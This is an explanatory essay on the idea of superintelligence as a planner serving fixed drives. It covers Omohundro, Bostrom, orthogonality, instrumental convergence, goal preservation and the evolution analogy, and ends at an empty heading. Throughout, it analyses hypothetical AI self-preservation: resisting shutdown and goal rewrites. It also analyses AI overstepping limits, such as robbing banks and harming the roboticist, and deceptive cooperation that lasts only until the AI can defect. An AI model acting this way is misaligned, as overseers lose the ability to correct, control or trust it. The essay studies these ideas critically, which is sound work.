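# The picture of superintelligence as a clever planner serving fixed, simple drives

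## What the picture claims and its roots in theories of the mind

In the drive-and-planner picture, a mind has a simple, fixed source of goals and a separate intelligence that finds ways to meet them. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have often described a future superintelligence (a system far more capable than people at nearly everything) as a highly skilled planner serving a very simple aim. Versions of the picture also appear in accounts of how evolution shaped human desires and in popular accounts of the brain. Its critics include proponents of shard theory, who hypothesize that values are learned circuits that form together with skills, and who doubt that learning produces minds divided this way.

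The best-known example of the picture is the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's chess-playing robot. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute conference talk, argued that even a chess machine would resist being switched off unless its designers took great care. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gave the robot a single goal, to win as many games as possible against good players, and described what it would do without being programmed to. The robot can't win games while unplugged, so it acts to stay plugged in, and if the roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, it looks for a way to stop the roboticist permanently. It breaks into computers for processing power and robs banks to pay for chess books and tutors. If someone tries to change its goal so that it also plays checkers, it resists, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro (2016),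 in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, remarked that a nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the reasoning, while some adults in lecture audiences stood up, red in the face, to object.

The reasoning is easy partly because the robot comes with a particular kind of mind already in place. Five claims describe it:

- The goal has its own source. A programmer supplied it, and no amount of thinking about chess would have produced the wish to win.
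- The goal is simple. One line states it.
- The goal is separate from intelligence. Put "win at checkers" in place of "win at chess" and the robot's general knowledge and cunning stay as they were.
- The planner serves the goal faithfully. Whatever the robot does, it does because it expects more wins.
- The robot never reviews the goal. It works out how to win, and never asks whether winning is worth a robbed bank.

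These claims are independent. A robot whose goal runs to ten thousand clauses about human welfare could serve that complex goal as single-mindedly as the chess fanatic serves its own. A goal might form during the same learning that produced the robot's skills, with no separate source or location, and still never change. A goal could also be stored in its own file, open to inspection, while habits from practice decide most of what the robot does, so that the goal is separate but the robot doesn't serve it faithfully. And a robot could pursue its goal for years without a lapse, then reconsider and drop it.

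Omohundro does not claim that all five hold for every machine. He says designers may at first leave a goal implicit in a complicated algorithm, but he expects the machine to make it explicit later. To fix the chess robot, he would add cooperative terms to what it values, which gives up simplicity but keeps the other four.

### Planners, goals and training

A planner is the part or process that predicts the results of actions and chooses among them. To predict these results, it needs a world model, which is a system's learned knowledge of how things are and what would follow from an action. The chess robot's world model includes the rules of chess, the fact that machines stop without electricity, and the fact that the man by the wall has his hand on the plug. The model contains no preferences, so it would be just as useful to a robot whose goal was to be unplugged.

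The preferences come from a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that one can describe an agent as seeking the highest expected number. Omohundro introduces it to handle conflicts: a robot that likes both chess and checkers needs some way to weigh an hour of one against an hour of the other. The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

This adds up the utilities of all possible outcomes *o*, each weighted by its probability given the action. Suppose U is the number of games won, and the robot would win 1,000 more games if it stayed on. If it does nothing, it estimates a 0.9 probability that the roboticist will unplug it, so it expects 100 wins. If it blocks the socket, that probability falls to 0.2 and it expects 800 wins. So it blocks the socket, even though U doesn't include survival.

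The formula describes a pattern of choices. An agent can fit the pattern without any component that stores U, just as a falling stone follows an equation without containing it. Showing that a machine behaves like a utility maximizer therefore does not show that its goal is a separate part.

Winning is the robot's final goal, something it wants for its own sake. Money is an instrumental goal, something it wants because it helps with another goal. The word "drive" has two meanings here. Omohundro uses it for instrumental goals that almost any final goal would produce, such as self-protection. An innate drive is a built-in circuit or rule that makes some outcomes rewarding before any learning, as hunger makes food rewarding. The "drive" in "drive-and-planner picture" is an innate drive, which supplies goals.

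The same behaviour can come from an innate drive or from reasoning that it serves some other goal. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (revised 2026), uses curiosity as an example. A learner that knows nothing probably needs an innate drive to explore, because it cannot yet see what knowledge is good for. A knowledgeable system trying to design a better solar cell may seek out surprises without any such drive, because it has learned that surprises tend to lead to better cells. An observer who saw only the exploring could not tell which system had the innate drive.

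Unlike the chess robot, most current AI systems have no utility function written in by a programmer. They are neural networks, which are long calculations containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are noise. During training, the network produces an output, a scoring rule grades it, and a procedure adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would improve the score. This cycle repeats a great many times.

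Where the score is a reward for how well an action turned out, a textbook version of the update for a weight *w* is

change in *w* = α × R × ∂ log *p*(action) / ∂*w*

Here α is a small step size, R is the reward, and the last term measures how much increasing *w* would raise the (log) probability of the action the network just took. R is positive after a win, so the update makes the moves of that game more likely, and negative after a loss, so the update makes them less likely. Byrnes notes that the same algorithm learns Go when given a different reward and different data.

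Reward in this sense is a training signal that strengthens the computations that came before it. Nothing in the rule requires the network to represent R, let alone to want it. Once training is over, an engineer can delete the code that calculates the reward without changing the moves the network plays. Omohundro's robot, by contrast, consults its utility function at every decision and would have no basis for choosing a move without it. A trained network may still come to pursue something, perhaps something like the reward, but that is a further claim about the effects of training and needs its own evidence.

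Even a machine that did pursue an internal score would differ from the chess robot. Omohundro points out that a robot whose goal was to raise its own win counter would increment the counter instead of playing chess.

### Hume on reason and the passions

The division between what sets ends and what finds means is much older than computers. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume attacked the common belief that a virtuous person is one whose reason overcomes passion. He argued that reasoning traces relations among ideas, as in arithmetic, and discovers causes and effects from experience, but that neither activity moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up an account to learn what sum will pay a debt, but the wish to pay it does not come from the arithmetic. In Hume's account, expecting pleasure or pain from something makes us feel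 desire or aversion toward it, and reasoning then extends that feeling to whatever would bring the thing about.

Hume then argues that if reason cannot start an action, it cannot stop one either, because only an opposing impulse can restrain a passion, and reason produces no impulses. He therefore denies that reason and passion are ever in combat, and writes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

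The passions in that line include calm ones, such as benevolence, the love of life, kindness to children and a general appetite for good, though it is easy to read the line as describing a clever servant with a brutish master. Hume says the calm passions cause so little disturbance that people mistake them for reason. What people call strength of mind is, for him, the calm passions prevailing over the violent ones.

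Passions can also change when beliefs change. Someone who longs for a fruit stops longing for it on learning that it does not taste good. Someone who wills an action as a means to an end becomes indifferent to it on discovering that it would not work. But Hume holds that a passion that rests on no false belief cannot be contrary to reason. In his notorious example, a man who would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched makes no error of reasoning.

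Hume clearly supports the claim that goals have a source other than reasoning. He gives weaker support to the claim that goals and reasoning are separate, because he distinguishes their roles without claiming that different parts of the mind perform them. His argument would still hold if the same neurons both held a desire and worked out how to satisfy it. He does not support the claim that the drives are simple. Unlike a planner that maximizes one quantity, the people he describes have many conflicting passions and often knowingly act against their own interest. Which passion prevails depends on their character and present mood.

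It is harder to tell whether Hume supports the claim that goals are not subject to review. The person who gives up the fruit presumably still likes good food, so a defender of the picture can reply that only a misinformed or instrumental want has gone. That seems a fair reading. But Hume does not argue in this section that the underlying passions stay the same for life, and the chess robot example depends on a goal that stays fixed.

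### The triune brain

In the twentieth century, scientists linked this division to parts of the brain. According to the McGill Office for Science and Society's *You Do Not Have a Lizard Brain*, scientists before the 1950s often spoke of an emotional brain and an intellectual one. The American neuroscientist Paul MacLean proposed three parts in a theory that he first formulated in 1959 and later named the triune brain. In his theory, a "lizard brain" handles instincts such as guarding territory, courtship and foraging. The limbic system, which surrounds it, produces emotion, and MacLean attributed it to early mammals. The outermost part, the neocortex, provides language and reasoning. *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* (Steffen, Hedges and Matheson, 2022) quotes his description of "three interconnected biological computers, each having its own special intelligence". The astronomer Carl Sagan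 heard MacLean speak in 1971 and popularized the idea in *The Dragons of Eden* (1977), which presented it as speculation and won a Pulitzer Prize.

Popular retellings differ on which part of the brain is in control. In some, the cortex struggles to restrain the lizard brain, which is the conflict between reason and passion that Hume denied. In others, the cortex serves the older parts of the brain, and only these retellings match the drive-and-planner picture. The entrepreneur Elon Musk has told it both ways while talking about AI. In a 2018 remark quoted on organism.earth's *Elon Musk* page, he said, "The cortex is mostly in service to the limbic system". Inverse reported that on a later podcast he described the cortex as trying to control the limbic system, and suggested that digital superintelligence might one day form a third layer above both.

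Neuroscientists reject the triune brain, and the simplest reason is that the layers did not evolve in that order. Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain* points out that the basal ganglia, the core of MacLean's reptilian layer, already existed in the earliest jawed fish. Evidence for an even earlier origin comes from the lamprey, a jawless fish whose ancestors split from ours about 520 million years ago. In *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement*, Cisek (2019) reports that its basal ganglia contain the same circuits as those of other vertebrates, so far as they have been studied. Part of its pallium, the forebrain region that gives rise to the cortex in mammals, has areas for vision, touch and movement control. Lampreys could have evolved these areas independently, but Cisek thinks common inheritance more likely because the wiring, synapses and chemical messengers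 also match. He concludes that vertebrates half a billion years ago had almost all the basic pieces of a mammalian brain, which would include precursors of all three of MacLean's layers.

Since then, mostly the proportions have changed. Steffen and colleagues compare the human brain to an elephant's trunk, which is an altered snout and not a new organ on top of one. Joseph Cesario, David Johnson and Heather Eisthen state the objection in the title of their 2020 article, *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*. The lizard brain is still taught, however. The McGill Office for Science and Society describes a survey of 20 introductory psychology textbooks in which most covered brain evolution, and almost all of those taught the idea.

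MacLean's division of labour is as mistaken as his history. Steffen and colleagues write that an emotional response involves the cortex and the brainstem as well as the amygdala, and that the hippocampus, usually counted as part of the "emotional" limbic system, is mainly involved in memory. They also deny that the brain has a fear circuit that stays inactive until danger activates it.

Cisek goes further and questions the idea of a thinking module between perception and action. He argues that Plato and Descartes needed one because they took the mind to be non-physical and had to connect it to the world through perception and action. Later scientists dropped the non-physical mind but kept the division into perception, thought and action.

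His lamprey example suggests what a brain without that layout might look like. A small object excites low-threshold cells in the tectum, a part of the midbrain, that turn the animal towards it, while a large looming object excites high-threshold cells there that make it move away. The same circuit selects the action and starts the movement, so there is no obvious line between goal and skill. But this is evidence about simple reactions, and an animal that plans several steps ahead might still have something more like a separate goal.

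Rejecting the triune brain theory does not rule out every two-part account of the brain. In *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains*, Imam, Kielo and colleagues (2026) call the lizard-brain story "utterly false" but defend a two-system view of their own. Across 182 mammal species, they found that those with a larger olfactory system than expected from the rest of the brain tend to have a smaller neocortex (a correlation of −0.63). They attribute this trade-off to a difference in how the two systems arrange information. The neocortex keeps neighbouring inputs next to each other in maps, while the olfactory and limbic regions scatter them. Neither system supplies goals for the other, and they note that the hippocampus and neocortex both deal with emotion, events and models of the world.

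Byrnes also calls the triune theory rubbish, but he still separates goals from learning. In his account, some parts of the brain learn from scratch within a lifetime, and a smaller set of inborn circuits sends them rewards. He thinks the earliest vertebrates already had both.

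## The goal as a replaceable and permanent part

One can also arrive at the drive-and-planner picture from decision theory, without making any claims about the brain. The expected-utility formula separates an agent's beliefs about the results of each action (P) from what the agent wants (U), so one can replace U without changing P.

Suppose a machine can buy a marsh or leave it alone. It considers two outcomes, a paperclip factory on the land or a surviving marsh. It estimates the chance of a factory at 0.9 if it buys the land and at 0.2 if it doesn't, because someone else might build there. The table gives the expected utility of each action for a machine that scores the factory 100 and the marsh 0, and for one with those scores reversed.

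| Action | P(factory) | P(marsh) | Machine that wants the factory | Machine that wants the marsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90 | 10 |
| Leave | 0.2 | 0.8 | 20 | 80 |

Although the two machines agree about every fact, the one whose goal is the factory buys and the one whose goal is the marsh leaves. Better forecasts would help both equally. This separation of goals from facts is the formal source of the idea that any goal can go with any level of intelligence. AI researchers long took it for granted. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of the field's standard model: "we build optimising machines, we feed objectives into them, and off they go".

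Even in the formula, the separation is not quite complete, because U can only score outcomes that the agent's world model can describe. Nobody could give a machine the goal of saving the marsh if it had no concept of a marsh.

### Which minds are possible

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) generalized the idea that a mind's goal can be swapped for another. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles. If intelligence and goals were the two axes of a graph, nearly every point would be a possible agent. His examples include a superintelligence that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and one that wants only to calculate more digits of pi.

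Bostrom's argument depends heavily on his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man might still plan superbly. Similarly, he argues that even if some moral facts would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, a brilliant planner might lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

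Bostrom draws support from Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate, but he does not rely on it. Even if beliefs could motivate, his argument would hold as long as an agent could have a standing desire strong enough to outweigh any motivation its beliefs produced. He also allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might have no room for a very complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

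The thesis is about which minds could exist. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence some chosen goal. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a commentary on his later book, points out similarly modest wording there, where Bostrom supposes that someone *could* program an AI with stable, overriding final goals. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis, again by arguing that agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. One of his cases is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that nobody could build in practice.

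The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones training is likely to produce. Predicting a trained network's goals would require knowledge of its data, its rewards and the way it learns, and the thesis covers none of these. But if the thesis is true, people cannot count on a machine to become kind simply because it has become clever.

Some positions fall between "any goal" and "one goal". In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) relays Armstrong's suggestion to think of an AI's goal as a point that moves as the AI develops, and to ask where it can come to rest. It can rest almost anywhere if orthogonality holds, but in only one place if every intelligent mind discovers the same morality and obeys it. There might also be a few dozen resting places, in which case designers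 would have to start the system near a good one.

### Drives that come from planning

Omohundro derives each of his "basic AI drives" from planning, as with the chess robot's self-protection and its bank robberies. His list also includes efficiency, because improving its search algorithm takes the chess robot effort once and helps in every later game, and self-improvement for much the same reason. The phrase is easy to misread as meaning urges like hunger and fear. Omohundro encouraged this reading by comparing the drives to those of animals, as tendencies that a system will act on unless something contradicts them.

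Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that a person might resist through willpower. He notes that most people find it useful to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

One way to tell the two apart is to see whether the desire remains when it is no longer useful. Someone who gets all their nutrients through a drip can still feel hungry. The chess robot wants to survive only so that it can win games, so if it became convinced that a stronger successor would win more in its place, it would have every reason to let the roboticist scrap it. Bostrom makes a similar point about software that can copy itself or move between machines, which might care very little about the survival of any particular body.

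In the drive-and-planner picture, Omohundro's drives belong to the planner. An engineer could not find and delete a survival drive in the chess robot, because the robot would work out the case for survival again the next time it planned.

Bostrom's version of the claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that certain subgoals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. How useful a subgoal is also depends on the agent's situation. An agent with good expert advisers may have little need to become more intelligent itself, and one that arrives after its rivals have taken everything may find that expansion is not worthwhile.

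### Why an agent would guard its goal

Omohundro and Bostrom both think an agent would protect its goal. Omohundro calls the utility function the most precious part of a system, and Bostrom thinks that protecting the goal is in a sense even more fundamental than staying alive.

Suppose an agent values only paperclips, and its owners plan to rewrite it tonight so that it values only staples. It expects to make 100 paperclips if it keeps its present goal, and 10 paperclips and 500 staples if the owners change it. The agent decides using its current utility function, which gives no value to staples or to its future self's delight in them. It therefore compares 100 paperclips with 10 and tries to stop the rewrite.

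An agent that instead judged each future by the goal it would have in that future would compare 100 satisfied wishes with 500 and welcome the change. It would do even better by coming to want something that already exists in huge quantities, such as sand. So the goal-preservation argument applies to agents that care about the future, see the change coming and judge it by their present goal.

Even these agents will accept a new goal when resisting would achieve less of the old one. If fighting off the rewrite would use up material for 95 paperclips, the agent expects 5 by resisting and 10 by giving in, so it gives in. In Omohundro's examples, a system that has become very poor might accept payment to start promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might accept a new goal that keeps part of the old one. Häggström imagines a paperclip maximizer captured by a stronger machine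 that cares about ecosystems. The captor threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the prisoner adopts its goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The prisoner agrees because that leads to more paperclips.

Bostrom adds milder cases. An agent might come to value promise-keeping for its own sake, so that others will trust it enough to make deals with it. It might also drop a part of its utility function that takes up a lot of memory and almost never affects a decision.

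### Whether dropping a goal is irrational

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), the philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis concerns only means-rationality, which an agent violates by having a goal and failing to take a means the goal requires. They argue that an agent never does this by abandoning its goal. If an agent gives up the goal of making paperclips, for example, it has not yet failed to take the required means while it has the goal, and by the time it fails to make paperclips, it no longer wants them.

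A critic made the obvious reply in Southan's LessWrong discussion of the paper, using a version of one of the paper's own examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose interest overnight and the wall will stay unfinished. She doesn't press it. According to the critic, she makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and knowingly gives up something she needs to get one.

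Southan and his co-authors had anticipated this as the "delay objection". They accept that it is normally irrational to throw away the means to one's end, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the failure can only come once the goal is gone.

The critic seems to be right about Marian, provided she wants the wall to be blue. Whether it is blue on Tuesday doesn't depend on whether she still cares, and on Monday she can see that it won't be blue. The exception is more convincing for wants that matter only while someone has them. Southan describes Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She gives up the goal and declines a slice the next day. It is hard to see what she has lost, perhaps because the point of eating cake depends on wanting it.

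Another commenter put the difference formally. An agent might add up the value of all future moments using its present utility function, or it might value each moment with whatever utility function it has by then. Only the first kind of agent guards its goal. The second would rush to rewrite itself to want something very easy, so it isn't indifferent to changes in its goals either. The commenter believed that researchers had tried, and so far failed, to find a satisfying formal description of an agent that is.

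In the same discussion, Southan described the paper's target as narrow. He agrees that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and he does not predict that AIs will drop their goals. He also finds it plausible that they will guard their goals for other reasons, for example because people do and current models seem to. But he argues that such reasons depend on what kind of AI people build, while Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a conclusion about almost any rational agent. That seems a fair correction. The planner in the drive-and-planner picture would guard its goal because it judges the whole future by its present utility function, but a mind could be rational without working that way.

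### Whether understanding changes the goal

In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig objects to a different assumption, that an agent can keep learning about the world without this affecting what it wants. He thinks a goal depends on the agent's understanding in two ways.

An AI may have to decide what its goal means. In an example Totschnig takes from the philosopher Steve Petersen, the AI has used up all the paper, and all the people who might want to clip it, and it is unclear whether the bent wires it goes on making are still paperclips. An AI that decided they were not would stop well before it had converted the universe. Using technical terms instead of everyday words would not settle such questions for good. Physicists define the metre through light, vacuum and the second, and those terms rest on theories that might turn out to be wrong. Someone ordered today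 to collect phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things, would have to decide what the order now meant.

This is the same gap in the formula, since U scores outcomes as the world model describes them and has to be adapted when the model changes. Bostrom accepts this, and expects an agent with new concepts to translate its old goal into them. One could say that the goal then stays the same in name, but Totschnig answers that this is little use to the people who set it, since they cannot predict the translation. Totschnig's point about meaning counts against the hope of fixing a machine's goal in advance and relying on it forever. It is much less reassuring about an AI whose goal is to make paperclips, because an AI that rethought the concept might settle on a stricter definition, or on one that included any bent wire.

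Totschnig argues that whether an AI pursues a goal also depends on whether the goal seems valid to it. An AI with a general understanding of the world would understand that a goal needs some value behind it and is otherwise "irrelevant and moot", so it would not pursue just any goal that people gave it. He calls this argument incontrovertible, but an AI could know that people expect goals to rest on reasons without holding its own goal to that standard. An expected-utility maximizer picks the action with the highest expected utility, and no step in that procedure checks whether the utility function U is justified. The AI would abandon a goal for lack of justification only if it already cared about having justified goals.

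Müller and Cannon reach a similar conclusion by examining the word "intelligence". In their reconstruction, the standard argument for existential risk has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think the first premise requires general intelligence, like that of humans but greater, while the second is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If so, the argument uses "intelligence" in two different senses.

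Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary Go program, AlphaGo+++. In the usual risk stories, the program can work out that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But it apparently never thinks that stabbing people hurts them and should be avoided, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. They argue that a program that can reason about its power supply, and not just the board, should also be able to ask whether winning is worth it.

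Häggström replies that the program can think about all of these things, but that considering a claim is different from accepting it. Greater intelligence makes it harder to believe the false claim that the moon is made of green cheese. Similarly, if "negative utility" means fewer Go wins, the claim that killing everyone has negative utility is false for this program. If it means more suffering, the program can accept the claim and carry on, since reducing suffering is not its goal. It needs a standard to compare its goal with another, and its only standard is its present goal.

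The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent paperclip maximizer couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better aim. Häggström answered that if it switched, its goal had been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier" all along. He later admitted that this reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which is part of what the critics dispute. Bostrom makes a similar argument about people. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to end up valuing that child for its own sake, and Bostrom suggests that this might serve a deeper wish to become a parent or a caring person. With enough ingenuity, one can redescribe any change in values this way, so the redescription is poor evidence that final goals are stable.

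Häggström also says his argument would fail if there were an objective morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn it, and anyone who learned it would act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it, but does not rule it out. Even if it held, people might not be safe, because the true morality might not favour keeping them around.

Müller and Cannon have shown that a superintelligence could think about its goal, but not what would lead it to a different one. Their evidence is that people reflect on their goals and revise them, but people have many wants and can judge one by another. A man might give up gambling because he loves his family, without relying on objective morality. A machine with a single goal has nothing else to judge that goal by. The case for a permanent goal is therefore strongest when the goal is simple.

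### Who expects a simple goal

The paperclip maximizer is the best-known example of a simple goal in the literature. The earliest known public mention is in a message that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, sent to the Extropians mailing list on 11 March 2003. He referred in passing to a "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". Bostrom used the same example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which he presented at a conference in Baden-Baden that summer. Since authors usually write conference papers months ahead, it is unclear from these dates who thought of it first.

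The two men drew different lessons from it. In one of Bostrom's versions, well-meaning programmers make a mistake when they design the goal, and the machine turns the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Yudkowsky later explained that he had meant a machine whose goal nobody chose. Its utility function looks random to humans, and the way to satisfy it that uses the fewest resources happens to be making tiny molecular shapes a bit like paperclips. He came to prefer the word "squiggles".

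In Yudkowsky's version, a complicated goal can still produce a simple result. If each object of some kind scores one point, the highest score comes from making each object as small as possible while it still counts. The universe would then fill up with copies of one small thing, even if the rule for what counts were long and strange.

In a later online exchange, Yudkowsky said it was not important that the squiggles be small or simple. Giant clocks would do as well, so long as they had no value even from a very broad-minded point of view. Asked how likely it was that an uncontrolled superintelligence would mainly value tiny squiggles, he guessed about one in four, but added that he had never considered the question before and could be off by a factor of ten or more. He said it would not shock him if such a system's goals were far more complicated than human ones.

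His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, moves further from the idea of a single clean goal. According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 4*, one question the chapter covers is what is so bad about AIs with "strange preferences". Another page of the supplement, *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?*, attributes a trained AI's behaviour to complicated internal mechanisms. These may settle into a new pattern once the AI is smarter or has more control over its surroundings, much as modern people eat very differently from their ancestors. The page describes the result as "weird drives" and "many motives that have little in common with what animates human beings". Yudkowsky and Soares therefore agree on this point with critics who point out that a trained network is unlikely to have one tidy goal.

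Omohundro chose his chess robot as a simple case to build intuition, and did not predict that advanced systems would resemble it. Bostrom comes closer to predicting simplicity. In 2012 he wrote that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human-like values, and that it was "probably technically easier" to build a superintelligence that cared only about the digits of pi than one that valued human welfare. That makes sense if programmers have to write the goal themselves, since writing one line is less work than describing everything people care about. It is much less clear for a neural network, because nobody writes down its goals, if it has any.

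### What depends on simplicity

Self-protection and resource gathering do not require a simple goal. Benjamin Todd, in *Why AI won't do what we want by default*, points out that even an AI with a good aim, such as making scientific discoveries, has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can make more discoveries by staying on. The agent needs one or more aims that reach into the future and enough skill to see what would help achieve them.

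A modest goal isn't necessarily safe either. Bostrom imagines a maximizer that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it might be 99% sure that all 32 meet the specification. Another inspection could raise that to 99.9%, and a bigger laboratory could raise it further. Each step gains less than the one before, but the agent has no other use for its resources, so it keeps acquiring more and checking again. The simplicity of the goal does matter here, because an agent with other interests would stop checking sooner and spend the resources on those interests instead, though that might be no better for people.

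To harm people, the agent need only care little about them and have some use for what they need. An agent with a thousand elaborate aims, none of them about people, would view farmland much as the paperclip maximizer does. It might cooperate for years while that served its aims. Bostrom warns against trusting such good behaviour, since it would end as soon as the agent expected to do better by other means.

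The simplicity of a goal affects how likely such indifference is. A one-line goal about paperclips leaves people out, whereas a complicated set of preferences learned from human data might well include some concern for them. Even a weak concern could matter a lot if sparing people took very little of the agent's resources. Häggström recalls a similar proposal by Bostrom that, if the true morality called for turning all matter into pleasure, one might convert nearly the whole universe and set aside the Milky Way for humans. But a preference that involves people would not necessarily benefit them. An AI that valued the sound of people thanking it might find that recordings required fewer resources than living people.

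When an agent's goal is complicated, its reason to resist changes to that goal also depends on how much of it would change. If engineers rewrote one of a thousand equally weighted aims, the agent would lose about a thousandth of what it cared about, and might not think that worth resisting. If they planned to replace all thousand, it would have as much reason to resist as the paperclip maximizer has.

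The simplicity of the goal matters most to the hopeful side of the argument. If an AI's goal were a single line in a separate file, engineers could read it before turning the machine on and correct it if it was wrong. If the goal were a thousand overlapping preferences spread through a network, they would have trouble even writing it down.

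## Evolution as a model of how AI gets its goals

Nobody writes down the goals of a trained network, so they have to be predicted from other evidence. Writers on AI risk have often used human evolution as a model, the one natural process that has produced minds able to do science and build cities.

Natural selection sorts gene variants by a single standard, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of a variant its bearers pass on, through their own children or by helping relatives who carry it. Our ancestors knew nothing of this standard, but they had innate drives, such as a taste for sugar and fat, sexual desire and a concern for status, and those who acted on them usually left more descendants. As human intelligence grew, people learned to remake their surroundings, and they can now satisfy these drives without serving the function that led selection to favour them.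 For example, they can get sweetness from sucralose, which has no nutritional value, and use contraception to have sex without having children.

In the analogy to AI, training corresponds to selection and the training score to fitness. A network that scores well for being helpful may have acquired some other aim that was only correlated with helpfulness during training. If it later becomes powerful enough to create options that training never included, it may choose one that serves this aim and does people no good.

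### From taste buds to superintelligence

Yudkowsky set out the biological half of the analogy in two essays from November 2007. The first, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, takes its title from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. Yudkowsky explains that a taste bud is a sensor connected to circuits that make an animal want more food like the food it has just eaten. It exists because the animal's ancestors liked sugar, ate fruit and had children. The taste bud contains no record of that history, just as a screwdriver contains no record of its designer's plan to turn screws. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* points out that if taste buds tracked fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

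The second essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, asks why natural selection didn't produce people who cared only about fitness. Yudkowsky thinks such a creature is possible in principle. It wouldn't need hunger, because it would eat knowing that starving animals don't reproduce, and it would stop eating sweets as soon as they harmed it. But it would need to know an enormous amount about what leads to reproduction, and people have known about natural selection for less than two centuries.

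Animals were learning from reward millions of years before any could make long-range plans. An animal that can't plan ahead can't work out that fat eaten in autumn will get it through the winter to mate in spring, but it can learn from a reward that arrives as soon as it eats. When brains capable of long-range planning appeared, they planned how to get the rewards that already existed. Yudkowsky calls this a relatively simple hack, much simpler than rebuilding the whole system around fitness. As a result, he writes, "One pure utility function splintered into a thousand shards of desire," meaning that evolution selected for fitness alone but produced animals that want many different things.

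Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, though. People have long understood what grandchildren are, and a single-minded wish for as many as possible would have tracked fitness quite well, but selection didn't produce that wish either. Having a concept of something is evidently not enough to make a creature care about that thing above everything else. This matters for AI because a network trained on human writing will certainly have a concept of kindness.

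Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the analogy in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, this time stressing how hard such outcomes are to predict. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives their example of the peacock's tail, which makes the bird easier for predators to see and catch. Nobody who knew only the rules of selection would have predicted it. The summary then describes a hypothetical AI that was rewarded in training when people expressed approval. With more power, it might drug people so that they always looked happy. Or it might have developed a stranger preference, best satisfied by something as unlike human flourishing as sucralose is unlike sugar.

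In the Clearer Thinking interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares used the analogy to argue that good behaviour in training is weak evidence of an AI's goals. Observers of early humans might think either that humans care about reproducing, or that they care about other things and will invent birth control as soon as they can. Both theories predict that early humans will have plenty of children, and that cleverer ones will have more, so the observers can't use the birth rate to choose between the theories. Similarly, an AI that cares about people and an AI with strange aims that overlap with helpfulness would both do well in training.

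The argument is right that an observation leaves the odds between two theories unchanged when both give it the same probability, but it covers only situations where the theories agree. Suppose that in situations unlike the training data, the first theory gives a 95% chance of good behaviour and the second gives 60%. If the AI behaves well in ten independent situations of this kind, the odds move by a factor of (0.95/0.60)¹⁰, or about 100, in favour of the first theory. Soares accepts the principle, since he tells people to look where the theories diverge, but he thinks the actual cases favour strange aims. He cites chatbots that encouraged users who were losing touch with reality, although the same chatbots, when asked what to do for such a person, recommended telling them to get some sleep.

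### Unfaithful to fitness, faithful to the drives?

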